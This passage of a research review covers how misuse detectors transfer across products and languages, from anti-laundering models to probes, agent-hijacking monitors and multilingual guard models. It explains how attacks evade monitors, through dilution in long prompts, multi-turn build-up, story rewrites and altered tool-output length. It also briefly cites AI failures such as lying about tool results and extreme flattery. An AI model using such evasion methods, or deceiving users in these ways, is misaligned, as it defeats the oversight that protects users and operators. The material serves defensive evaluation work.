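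The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested machine learning models for detecting money laundering. For the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), researchers generated artificial payments within and between countries and hid complex laundering schemes among them. They then tested the models on the data visible to a single institution, across a whole country, and across several countries together.

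The models did best when a central system combined encrypted payments from all the countries and analysed the network of accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub's project page reports that the new approach detected up to three times as much laundering as the current one, in which each bank works alone and relies on fixed rules, and produced up to 80% fewer false positives. These are the best results, not typical ones. The new approach also used both more data and better methods, so a bank that replaced its rules with machine learning but shared nothing might get part of the benefit.

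The report warns that federated learning across borders could detect less laundering than a central system. The loop example suggests why. Bank B gets a model that has learned from other banks' customers, but B can apply it only to the payments it sees. B may learn that certain accounts look suspicious, but it can't see the payment from C back to A. Project Aurora therefore also considers a compromise in which each country combines its banks' encrypted payments centrally and the countries then train a joint model through federated learning.

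Because the data were artificial, the researchers knew exactly which accounts were laundering money, which no real bank can know. But they were looking for schemes they had designed themselves. Real launderers may behave differently and would probably adapt once banks started using the system. The BIS concluded from the first phase that real-world tests were essential, and in July 2025 it announced a second phase that would include them.

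### Do small banks gain more than large ones?

A small bank, like Worldline in its new market, has few labelled frauds of its own, so it should benefit most from other members' examples. A large bank may already have enough data on common frauds and gain mainly on rare ones, or on schemes that pass through other banks.

Neither trial's headline result can settle this, because each is a single figure for the whole group. The institutions in Swift's trial were also not small. Swift named HSBC, Deutsche Bank and BNY Mellon among the ten that first agreed to test federated learning.

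A joint model may mostly fit its largest member. This follows from the averaging formula if members' customers differ, but it is unclear how much it matters in practice. A shared threshold can also mostly fit the largest member. Suppose the three banks in the earlier example use a joint model with one threshold, set to flag 1% of their combined genuine payments. For simplicity, the table treats all their payments as genuine.

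| | Genuine payments | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 8,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| Medium bank | 1,500,000 | 30,000 | 2% |
| Small bank | 500,000 | 30,000 | 6% |
| All three | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The group meets its target exactly, but the small bank wrongly flags one genuine payment in 17. Perhaps many of its customers are migrants who send money abroad, which is unusual at the large bank and so gets a high score.

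The small bank could still be better off in the group. If the joint model ranks the bank's payments better than any model the bank could train alone, the bank can use the joint model and set its own threshold. But if the model scores ordinary transfers abroad as high as fraud, a stricter threshold would miss the fraud too. Weighting the banks equally in the average would increase the small bank's influence from 5% to a third, but it would also let a model trained on relatively few frauds affect everyone else. To choose between these options, the members would have to report false positives and detected fraud separately for each bank, which some may be reluctant to show their competitors.

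## Do AI misuse detectors work on products they were not built for?

The banks in the previous section all scored payments, but one company's AI products can differ much more. A chatbot receives a question, a coding assistant may receive an entire codebase, and an agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as email and payment services, produces a long record of actions.

### From one Google product to another

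Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The everyday prompts in their training data came from one Google product. They used everyday non-coding prompts from a second product to choose thresholds, and coding prompts from the same product for the final test.

The change of product caused little trouble by itself. Every probe flagged less than 2% of the short coding prompts, and most flagged about 1% or less. This suggests that the probes' weights carried over. It doesn't show that an old threshold would also have worked, because the thresholds already reflected the second product's traffic.

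The detectors performed much worse on long prompts. The team imitated a coding tool that sends whole codebases by surrounding requests with code until the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They placed the attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The last two rows of the table show language models that the team simply asked to classify each prompt.

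| Detector | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Maximum-based probe | 1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11% | 55% |
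| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% |

The linear and attention probes failed silently, and the maximum-based probe failed loudly.

### Why a long prompt hides an attack

A linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the model's activations at token j, and w is the probe's learned weights. Suppose tokens in an attack score 3, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above 0. A 100-token prompt with 40 attack tokens averages 0.6, so the probe flags it. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 40 attack tokens averages −0.9998. A harmless prompt averages −1, which is too close for any threshold to separate the two reliably.

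An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. If each attack token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the short prompt scores almost 3, but the long one still scores −0.83 because it has more than 20,000 ordinary tokens for every attack token.

Using the highest token score instead of an average prevents harmless text from diluting an attack, but it makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more chances to contain a harmless token that happens to score high. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger a false alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

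### What fixed the long prompts, and what stayed weak

The rolling-window probe is a compromise between the two. It averages scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. This way, an attack is averaged only with the text right next to it, and a single odd token has less effect. The team trained this probe entirely on short prompts, yet it missed only 3% of long attacks. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

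Both fixes depended on knowing that length was the problem. They are therefore good evidence that a developer can prepare a probe for a difference between products that it knows about, but much weaker evidence that the probe will work when the products differ in a way nobody expected.

The rolling-window probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten requests.

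Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of detector, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The combination can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it doesn't send those prompts to the language model. Google has used the findings in probes that now run on Gemini.

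### Agents that use unfamiliar tools

An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection has to act through the agent's tools, so a detector can look for signs of hijacking in the record of tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki tested such detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They used AgentDrift, a collection of about 12,500 artificial sessions covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. No tool appears in more than one domain, so leaving a domain out of the training data simulates a move to a product with entirely new tools.

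One detector combined counts of how often the agent called each tool with ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. The threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. When the detector had trained on all five domains, it flagged between 12% and 32% of harmless sessions, depending on the domain. On a domain it had not trained on, it flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions.

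A session with only unfamiliar tools has a count of zero for every tool the detector knows, and no training session looked like that. These zeros happened to raise the detector's estimated odds of an attack five- to sevenfold for every session in the new domain.

A simpler detector that used only the ten behavioural features ranked sessions worse than the combined detector in four of the five familiar domains, but better in all five new ones. Abbasi and colleagues also hid tool names gradually, and the combined detector lost its advantage once about half the tools were unfamiliar. A company that chose between the two using familiar data would therefore probably pick the wrong one for a new product. This reversal may not happen everywhere, since a similar test on recorded sessions from real models didn't consistently reproduce it.

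Training can prepare a detector for unfamiliar tools. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when every tool had appeared in its training data and 74% when none had. After the team hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7% regardless of how many tools were unfamiliar. The change did not worsen performance on familiar tools.

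Thresholds also failed to carry over for a detector that had no such gap in its inputs. It reads each step as text, so it can process new tool names, and it still ranked sessions well in new domains (AUROC 0.90 to 0.96). But with the threshold unchanged, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in medicine, coding and web browsing, and its detection rate fell from 80% to 35% in banking and 62% in email.

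### Resetting the threshold without labels

A company launching a product usually has plenty of sessions but no labels. Abbasi and colleagues therefore tried using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to set the threshold, so that the detector raised alerts at the same rate as in its original domain.

This lowered the combined detector's average false positive rate to between 22% and 31%. But when the researchers assumed that only 2% of sessions were attacks, the sequence-reading network caught 12% to 27% of them, compared with 68% on familiar data.

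The method controls how many alerts the detector raises, but not which sessions it flags. If the detector has become worse at ranking sessions, the same number of alerts will include more harmless sessions. The method also needs an assumption about how common attacks are, because the alert rate includes both real and false alerts. Mojdeh's spam filters had the same weakness when they learned from unlabelled mail.

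### Near perfect on two benchmarks, useless between them

Abbasi and colleagues next took the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions from five commercial models. All the detectors ranked these sessions at about chance level, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when they trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so the sessions can be classified.

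A detector based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but only 0.52 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, the strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly every hijacked session and in no harmless one. Like "george" in the spam data, these words show where an example came from, which explains why the detector did not transfer.

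The behavioural features had a similar problem. On AgentDrift, shorter tool outputs were a sign of attack, but on AgentDojo, longer ones were a weak sign of attack. Attackers can also influence output length, and when the researchers altered it, the share of attacks the combined detector caught fell from 77% to 3%.

One detector, AlignmentCheck, did carry over. Meta released it as part of an open-source security package. It is a prompt that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and has the model judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. With an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt, so this score may be slightly inflated.

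The monitor would still produce mostly false alarms. It flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.096, or about nine false alerts for each real one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision was 0.32 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift, where the monitor flagged 31% of harmless sessions. Even the detector that transferred best would need its false positive rate checked on each new product.

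The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful hijack, so this experiment can't show which difference made the trained detectors fail.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers often test prompt classifiers on randomly chosen examples from the same sources as the training data, as Pfahringer initially did with spam filters. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

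The comparison used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The usual method of random splits therefore overstated performance on unseen datasets by 8.4 points. On three other models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

An average is little help in predicting how a probe will do on a particular dataset. For the six datasets that came with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. Results also depended on the model. The probe on Llama caught 99% of one collection of attacks on agents without being trained on it, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

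Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly just by recognising its dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset, and it was right up to 97% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts hardly changed the AUROC. Seven standard methods for improving transfer changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

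How well a probe transfers depends on how different the new task is. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a simple probe by pooling a few labelled pairs from each of four collections about legal and professional rules and seven about safety, such as toxic chat. When they left out one collection and tested the probe on it, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 after local calibration. A model that only counted words also scored 0.73. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.55 when they left out all the safety collections and to 0.48 when they left out all the rules collections, both of which are about chance.

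A company with several products could run this kind of test on its own data by training a detector on all but one product and testing it on the one left out. The result would be more useful than one from a random split, though the company would still learn little about attackers who adapt.

### Had the guard models seen the test?

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the model's training data may have included published test prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

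The new set also contained a larger share of harmful prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything would therefore be less accurate on the new set even if it had never seen the published prompts. Young's totals make it possible to estimate how each guard did on harmful prompts alone, assuming it handled the ten new harmless prompts about as well as harmless prompts in general.

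| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts judged correctly, published | Harmful prompts judged correctly, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | about 91% | about 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 85% | 47% | about 83% | about 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51% | 25% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56% | 50% | about 50% | about 49% |

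Nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall comes from the different mix of prompts. The model missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall, which reflects a real drop in performance.

Harder prompts probably explain much of Qwen3Guard's fall. Young wrote most of the new prompts to look like ordinary business or research requests. One example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many reviewers would allow. Errors on such prompts may come from a different definition of misuse as much as from a weak detector.

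Qwen3Guard did better than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on published prompts and worse on new ones, which difficulty alone doesn't easily explain. Leakage, overfitting to the style of published attacks, or a narrower definition of harm could each cause that reversal. Distinguishing these would require new prompts as blatant as the published ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those too, leakage would be an unlikely explanation.

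Guard models can also fail on new problems when leakage is practically ruled out. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guards on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, and checked samples for accidental overlap. The failures included jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about whether a tool had worked, so the test covered the model's behaviour as well as its users'. At a low false positive rate, the guards caught an average of 39% of the unseen failures.

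Adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than a guard with 20 times as many parameters provided. These detectors would be harder to use just after a move to a new product, because ordinary conversations there also look unlike the training data.

### Do general models transfer better than specialised ones?

AlignmentCheck's result suggests that one answer to the transfer problem is to ask a capable general model whether something is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) argues that general ability matters more than specialised training. Its BELLS evaluation compared six general models with five specialised products on harmful, borderline and harmless prompts, some of them disguised.

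All six general models ranked above all five specialised products. GPT-4 ranked first, catching about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught almost no plainly worded harmful requests, although they caught some known jailbreaks.

That comparison partly reflects what the products are for. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate a model, so it isn't surprising that it ignores a plain harmful question. A company could still mistakenly use it as a general misuse detector, and BELLS shows that it would perform badly. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions, and it scored almost the same as the lowest-scoring general model. GPT-4 had also helped to label the prompts, which may have raised its score, although human reviewers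 checked the harmful and borderline ones. Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single prompts and had no access to the detectors that large AI companies use internally.

Results from a shared task on judging whether AI systems had behaved safely also favoured general models. According to *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a classifier trained for the task scored 0.83 on familiar data and 0.45 on the test data. An entry that combined instructions to Claude models with hand-written patterns for recognising refusals scored 0.66.

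In other tests, however, probes caught more attacks than general models did, even on data unlike what the probes had trained on. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a general model, missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts, while a small probe trained only on short prompts missed 3%. In Fomin's tests, a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught between 11% and 93% of instructions hidden in documents, depending on how Fomin worded the question. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. With the best usable wording, the model caught 46%, while a probe trained without that dataset caught 68% at the same false positive rate.

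Sadhu and colleagues offer the clearest comparison, because they tested the same detectors on the kind of task they were built for and on an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar task was to spot breaches of rules on subjects such as data protection and finance. The familiar task was represented by seven safety benchmarks, and the last column shows F1 averaged over their harmful and harmless items. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

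| Detector | AUROC, rule breaches | F1 at original threshold | F1 after local reset | F1 on safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| General model (8B) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

At their original thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of rule breaches. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases as well as the general model did (first column), and most of the general model's large lead over it disappeared after Sadhu and colleagues reset Qwen3Guard's threshold with ten labelled pairs of local cases. On safety, the two strongest guards beat the general model.

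General models therefore have an advantage on a new task, but much of that advantage is that their default verdicts can be used immediately. A developer can also change a general model's instructions without collecting training data. OpenAI took this approach when it launched its coding product. Its *Codex system card* describes two new monitors, one for malware and one for other tasks that break OpenAI's policies, and both are language models with written instructions. A specialised detector may well be better as well as cheaper for a company that has labelled examples from its own product, or a task close to what the detector was built for.

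### When the new product has different rules

Products can also differ in what counts as misuse, as in the penetration tester's case. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors can apply a product's rule when they are given it. They first deleted the rule from each case or replaced it with one from an unrelated field. Their own probe did just as well as before, so it was reacting to cases that sounded like violations rather than applying the rule.

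They then wrote cases in which the right verdict depends on the rule. In one, a bank is allowed to make reduced checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 for ordinary customers and below $5,000 for institutions. Reduced checks on an account with $2,500 break the rule if the owner is an ordinary customer but not if it is an institution. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts, so the right verdict can't be worked out from the rule or the account details alone.

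On 200 sets of such cases, the ready-made guards and probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. Even a guard designed to read a supplied policy changed its verdict only 7% of the time when the researchers replaced the rule a case had broken with one that allowed the same conduct.

The general model did no better when it had to answer in one word, with an AUROC of 0.51. When it could reason step by step first, it reached 0.85 on a sample of 40 sets. The researchers didn't give the two versions equal compute, and reasoning about every request would take a lot of it. But the result suggests that adding "approved penetration testers may request exploits" to a fast detector's input would often leave its verdicts unchanged.

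## Do detectors tuned in one language work in another?

When a company opens its chatbot to Arabic speakers, the product and its rules may stay the same, but nearly every word the detector processes will be different. Labelled examples of misuse are mostly in English, so developers often train detectors for other languages on machine translations of English data.

A detector can fail people who use a language by blocking or reporting them for ordinary speech (over-flagging) or by missing abuse in that language (under-protection).

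Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both in eleven languages, using public hate-speech detection tests that native speakers wrote or checked. One part of the tests contains harmless look-alikes of hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The other contains implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. Each language had about 900 look-alikes and 140 implicit cases, but in most languages the slower detectors were run on only some of the look-alikes.

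The five detectors were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

### How a word list or a threshold decides who loses

The table shows the two simplest detectors in five of the languages. The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed |
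|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 61% | 52% | 42% |
| French | 21% | 74% | 42% | 54% |
| Portuguese | 29% | 75% | 58% | 25% |
| Arabic | 4% | 100% | 44% | 52% |
| Romanised Hindi | 0% | 100% | 58% | 19% |

In English, the word list flagged 53% of the harmless look-alikes but only 39% of the implicit hate, which is worse than random flagging. In Arabic, it flagged almost nothing and caught no implicit hate, leaving Arabic speakers under-protected. The list's creators built it partly by automatically translating an Italian source, and it covers some languages much better than others.

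A longer list doesn't solve this. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back into the English list, misses fell from 61% to 46%, but false flags rose from 53% to 70%. Much of the hate the list caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false flags.

The classifier doesn't use a word list, but its fixed threshold of 0.5 had a similar effect. Its typical score for a harmless look-alike was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so it missed more hate in French and raised more false flags in Portuguese. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.73 for the classifier and −0.91 for the word list, so languages with fewer false flags usually had more missed hate. Setting a separate threshold for each language would mostly trade one error for the other here, because the classifier's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.64.

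### Why did larger models help nine languages and not the other two?

The guard models ranked the cases better, but mainly in nine of the eleven languages. The next table compares those nine with the two exceptions, Arabic and romanised Hindi.

| | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate missed, English | 15% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Hate missed, Arabic | 50% | 63% | 16% |
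| Hate missed, romanised Hindi | 72% | 77% | 40% |
| AUROC, average of nine languages | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard missed more hate than the smaller one. It also flagged fewer harmless cases (29% instead of 43%), so the difference was mostly that it flagged less overall, and it wasn't much better at distinguishing hate from harmless text that resembles it. A company that switched to the larger model and looked only at average performance would see a clear improvement and might not notice that Arabic speakers had less protection than before.

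The native speakers who labelled these cases did better than the models, so the text contained enough information to classify most of them correctly. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) was 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues don't test why. One plausible explanation is that a larger model learns more from its training examples, but only benefits if they resemble the inputs it later receives. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another multilingual guard, makes the similar point that a guard can understand a language well and still perform badly in it because it was never trained to draw the line between safe and unsafe content in that language.

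The script is an obvious possible cause of the guards' poor results in Hindi, since a model trained mostly on Devanagari text may not recognise the same words in Latin letters. This can't be a limit of the technology in general, because the much simpler toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 in romanised Hindi, higher than all three guards. The Arabic results are harder to explain. PolyGuard was trained on Arabic, but mostly on translated chatbot conversations, which may contain little of the hate that Arabic speakers write themselves.

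PolyGuard also made both kinds of error in Arabic. It flagged 69% of harmless look-alikes, more than in any other language, and its 16% miss rate was nearly three times the highest rate in any other language except romanised Hindi.

The word list and all three guards flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there (tied with Arabic for the word list). Comparing only false positives would have made romanised Hindi look like the language where these detectors worked best.

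### Limits of the hate-speech test

Developers built the guards to judge requests to an AI model, but Sabadin and colleagues gave them hateful statements as if they were requests. A guard that does badly on this test might still detect an Arabic request for malware. Hate speech also depends unusually heavily on tone and culture, so detection of cyber misuse or fraud may carry over better across languages.

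The test cases came from templates, with only about 20 templates of implicit hate per language. The cases in different languages aren't translations of one another, so some of the differences between languages could come from how people wrote the cases. The eleven languages are all fairly well resourced, and some of the test cases may have been in the detectors' training data, since the English ones have been public since 2021. Both would make the results look better than they should.

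All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is an adviser. This conflict of interest is unlikely to have skewed the error rates much, because they come from public tests and open models, and the team released the output for every case.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour is a better target for detection than harmful vocabulary because it is much the same in every language. Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. No list of words can distinguish the two, because doing so requires knowing who is speaking and what they said before. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether a system that can do this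 treats languages more equally, and they know of no public test set for it.

### How much of a gap is chance?

The gap in measured error rate between a detector's best and worst languages, a natural figure to report, is larger than zero even when the detector works equally well in every language. Suppose its true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and a company tests 100 cases per language. By chance, some languages will get slightly easier cases and others slightly harder ones, and the gap is measured between the two extremes.

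The size of the effect can be estimated from the standard error of each measured rate, which is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases. Here that is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure by simulation. The expected gap falls to 4.6 points with 400 cases per language and rises to 11.1 with 20 languages of 100 cases each.

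Resampling the data many times, the usual way to put a margin of error on such a figure, doesn't work here because the highest value minus the lowest can't be negative. As a result, the interval never included zero in simulations where the true gap was zero. The paper instead recommends shuffling the results across languages at random and seeing how large a gap appears. Cases from the same template have to stay together, because a detector tends to get them all right or all wrong.

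By this test, the larger Qwen3Guard has a real gap between languages in how much hate it misses. The gap was 69 points between English and romanised Hindi, compared with about 24 from shuffling. The test does not show a real gap in false flags. The model flagged 31% of harmless look-alikes in Polish and 20% in romanised Hindi, a difference of 11 points, compared with about 12 from shuffling alone.

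A company needs about 200 independent cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language's error rate is 10 points above the rest, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points. It has to label that many harmless messages and that many cases of misuse in each language, though it may have found only a few dozen real cases of misuse in some of them.

### One toxicity score in German and English

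Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found a large difference between languages in the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API, which many organisations, including Reddit and The New York Times, have used. The API scores each text from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly treat anything above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.7 as toxic, whatever the language.

The team scored German tweets about Covid vaccines, machine-translated them into English, and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Both are far below the usual thresholds, so the typical tweet would not have been moderated in either language. But the highest scores differed too, and at the same threshold a platform would have moderated about four times as many tweets in German as in translation.

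Machine translation may have made the tweets more polite, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Italian tweets that went through the same translation program scored almost the same before and after, with a median change of −0.006. *From One to Many* (2024) checked the opposite direction by translating 50 toxic English sentences, and the average score was higher in German and Portuguese.

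A few exact values also made up more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the repeated values, and outsiders couldn't inspect the model to find the cause. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, so Google may have fixed the problem since.

### Dialects of the same language

Reporting one result per language can hide the same problem between dialects of that language. Sabadin and colleagues review several studies of African American English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. That year, Davidson and colleagues also trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

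More data wouldn't necessarily fix this, since English already has more than any other language. Part of the problem is the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. A company that tests its detector against labels made without that information will count some false flags as correct detections, so its measured false positive rate will be too low.

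The labels can also cause under-protection. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on those annotators' labels would tend to wrongly flag posts in African American English and miss abuse aimed at Black people.

### A detector that trained only on safe English

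The strongest-looking evidence for transfer comes from *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, T3, learns from safe English text alone and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. Three language models each convert a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. T3 then uses these lists to measure how close a new text is to its safe examples, and gives more unusual texts higher scores. This could work across languages if the models give a sentence and its translation nearly the same numbers.

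One version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.982 on two multilingual collections of harmful text, which together cover 15 languages. It did equally well in Arabic and Hindi. A small version of PolyGuard ranged from 0.84 in Hindi to 0.99 in Chinese on one of the collections.

These results measure ranking, so they don't show whether one threshold would work in every language. According to *Exstill* (2026), native speakers translated the toxic prompts in RTP-LX and adapted them to 28 languages, so at least one of the two collections isn't plain machine translation.

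A bigger problem is that Ganguly and colleagues compared the harmful text in each language with the same collection of safe prompts, and they describe no harmless text from the same source and language as the harmful text. An AUROC of 0.98 in Korean therefore doesn't show that T3 can distinguish harmful Korean messages from ordinary ones. T3 might give ordinary Korean messages high scores too, because they are unlike the safe examples. It might also only be detecting which collection a text came from, as some detectors in the previous section did, and that would be about as easy in every language.

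This concern is serious because, elsewhere in the paper, T3's AUROC was about 0.5 on a dataset whose safe and harmful replies closely resembled each other. However, T3 reached 0.98 on English attacks disguised as a student's questions, so it doesn't rely only on crude differences. A test on everyday messages in each language would show how much of the transfer is real.

### Thirteen languages to cover a hundred

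In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025), who work at the AI security company Repello AI, built a detector from a language model trained on text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, recorded how the model represented each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. They then trained the detector on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total, hoping that it would also work in the other languages in each group.

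A detector trained only on Hindi, a neighbouring language, worked about as well in Sindhi (F1 of 0.861) as one trained on Sindhi itself (0.856). For languages in Hindi's group, training on Hindi also worked better than training on Chinese (0.863 against 0.827). Results were steadier for languages in Latin script, except Icelandic, probably because these languages share pieces of words with better-resourced ones.

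The larger version of CREST had average F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.86 in eleven low-resource languages it wasn't trained on, compared with 0.86 in English. F1 is calculated from the detector's decisions, so this is better evidence than T3's AUROC of how a fixed threshold performs across languages.

But some of the six benchmarks behind these averages, such as HarmBench, are collections of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. On the Aegis benchmark, which contains both safe and unsafe examples, the losses were bigger, with F1 falling from 0.85 in English to 0.80 in Thai and 0.78 in Icelandic and Hausa.

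Machines had also translated the training and test text for every language except English, so the detector may partly have learned to read translated English. On one collection that wasn't translated, which covers culturally specific harms, the larger version's F1 was only 0.57. On another, from India, it was 0.82. The subjects also differ, so translation may not explain the whole difference, but Bansal and Mishra treat the weaker result as a sign of the problem.

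### PolyGuard and the trouble with translated tests

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained their guard on 1.91 million examples, about three-quarters of them machine-translated and the rest from real conversations. On their own test of 29,000 translated examples, the 7B version had an F1 of 0.87 for harmful requests, compared with 0.68 for the best competing guard.

On other collections, its F1 was lower outside English, falling from 0.91 to 0.83 on RTP-LX and from 0.72 to 0.35 on XSafety. The small version's F1 on XSafety also fell by half, but in Ganguly and colleagues' tests its AUROC on XSafety was no lower in other languages than in English. This is consistent with a threshold that doesn't carry over between languages, but it is weak evidence because the two teams used different harmless text.

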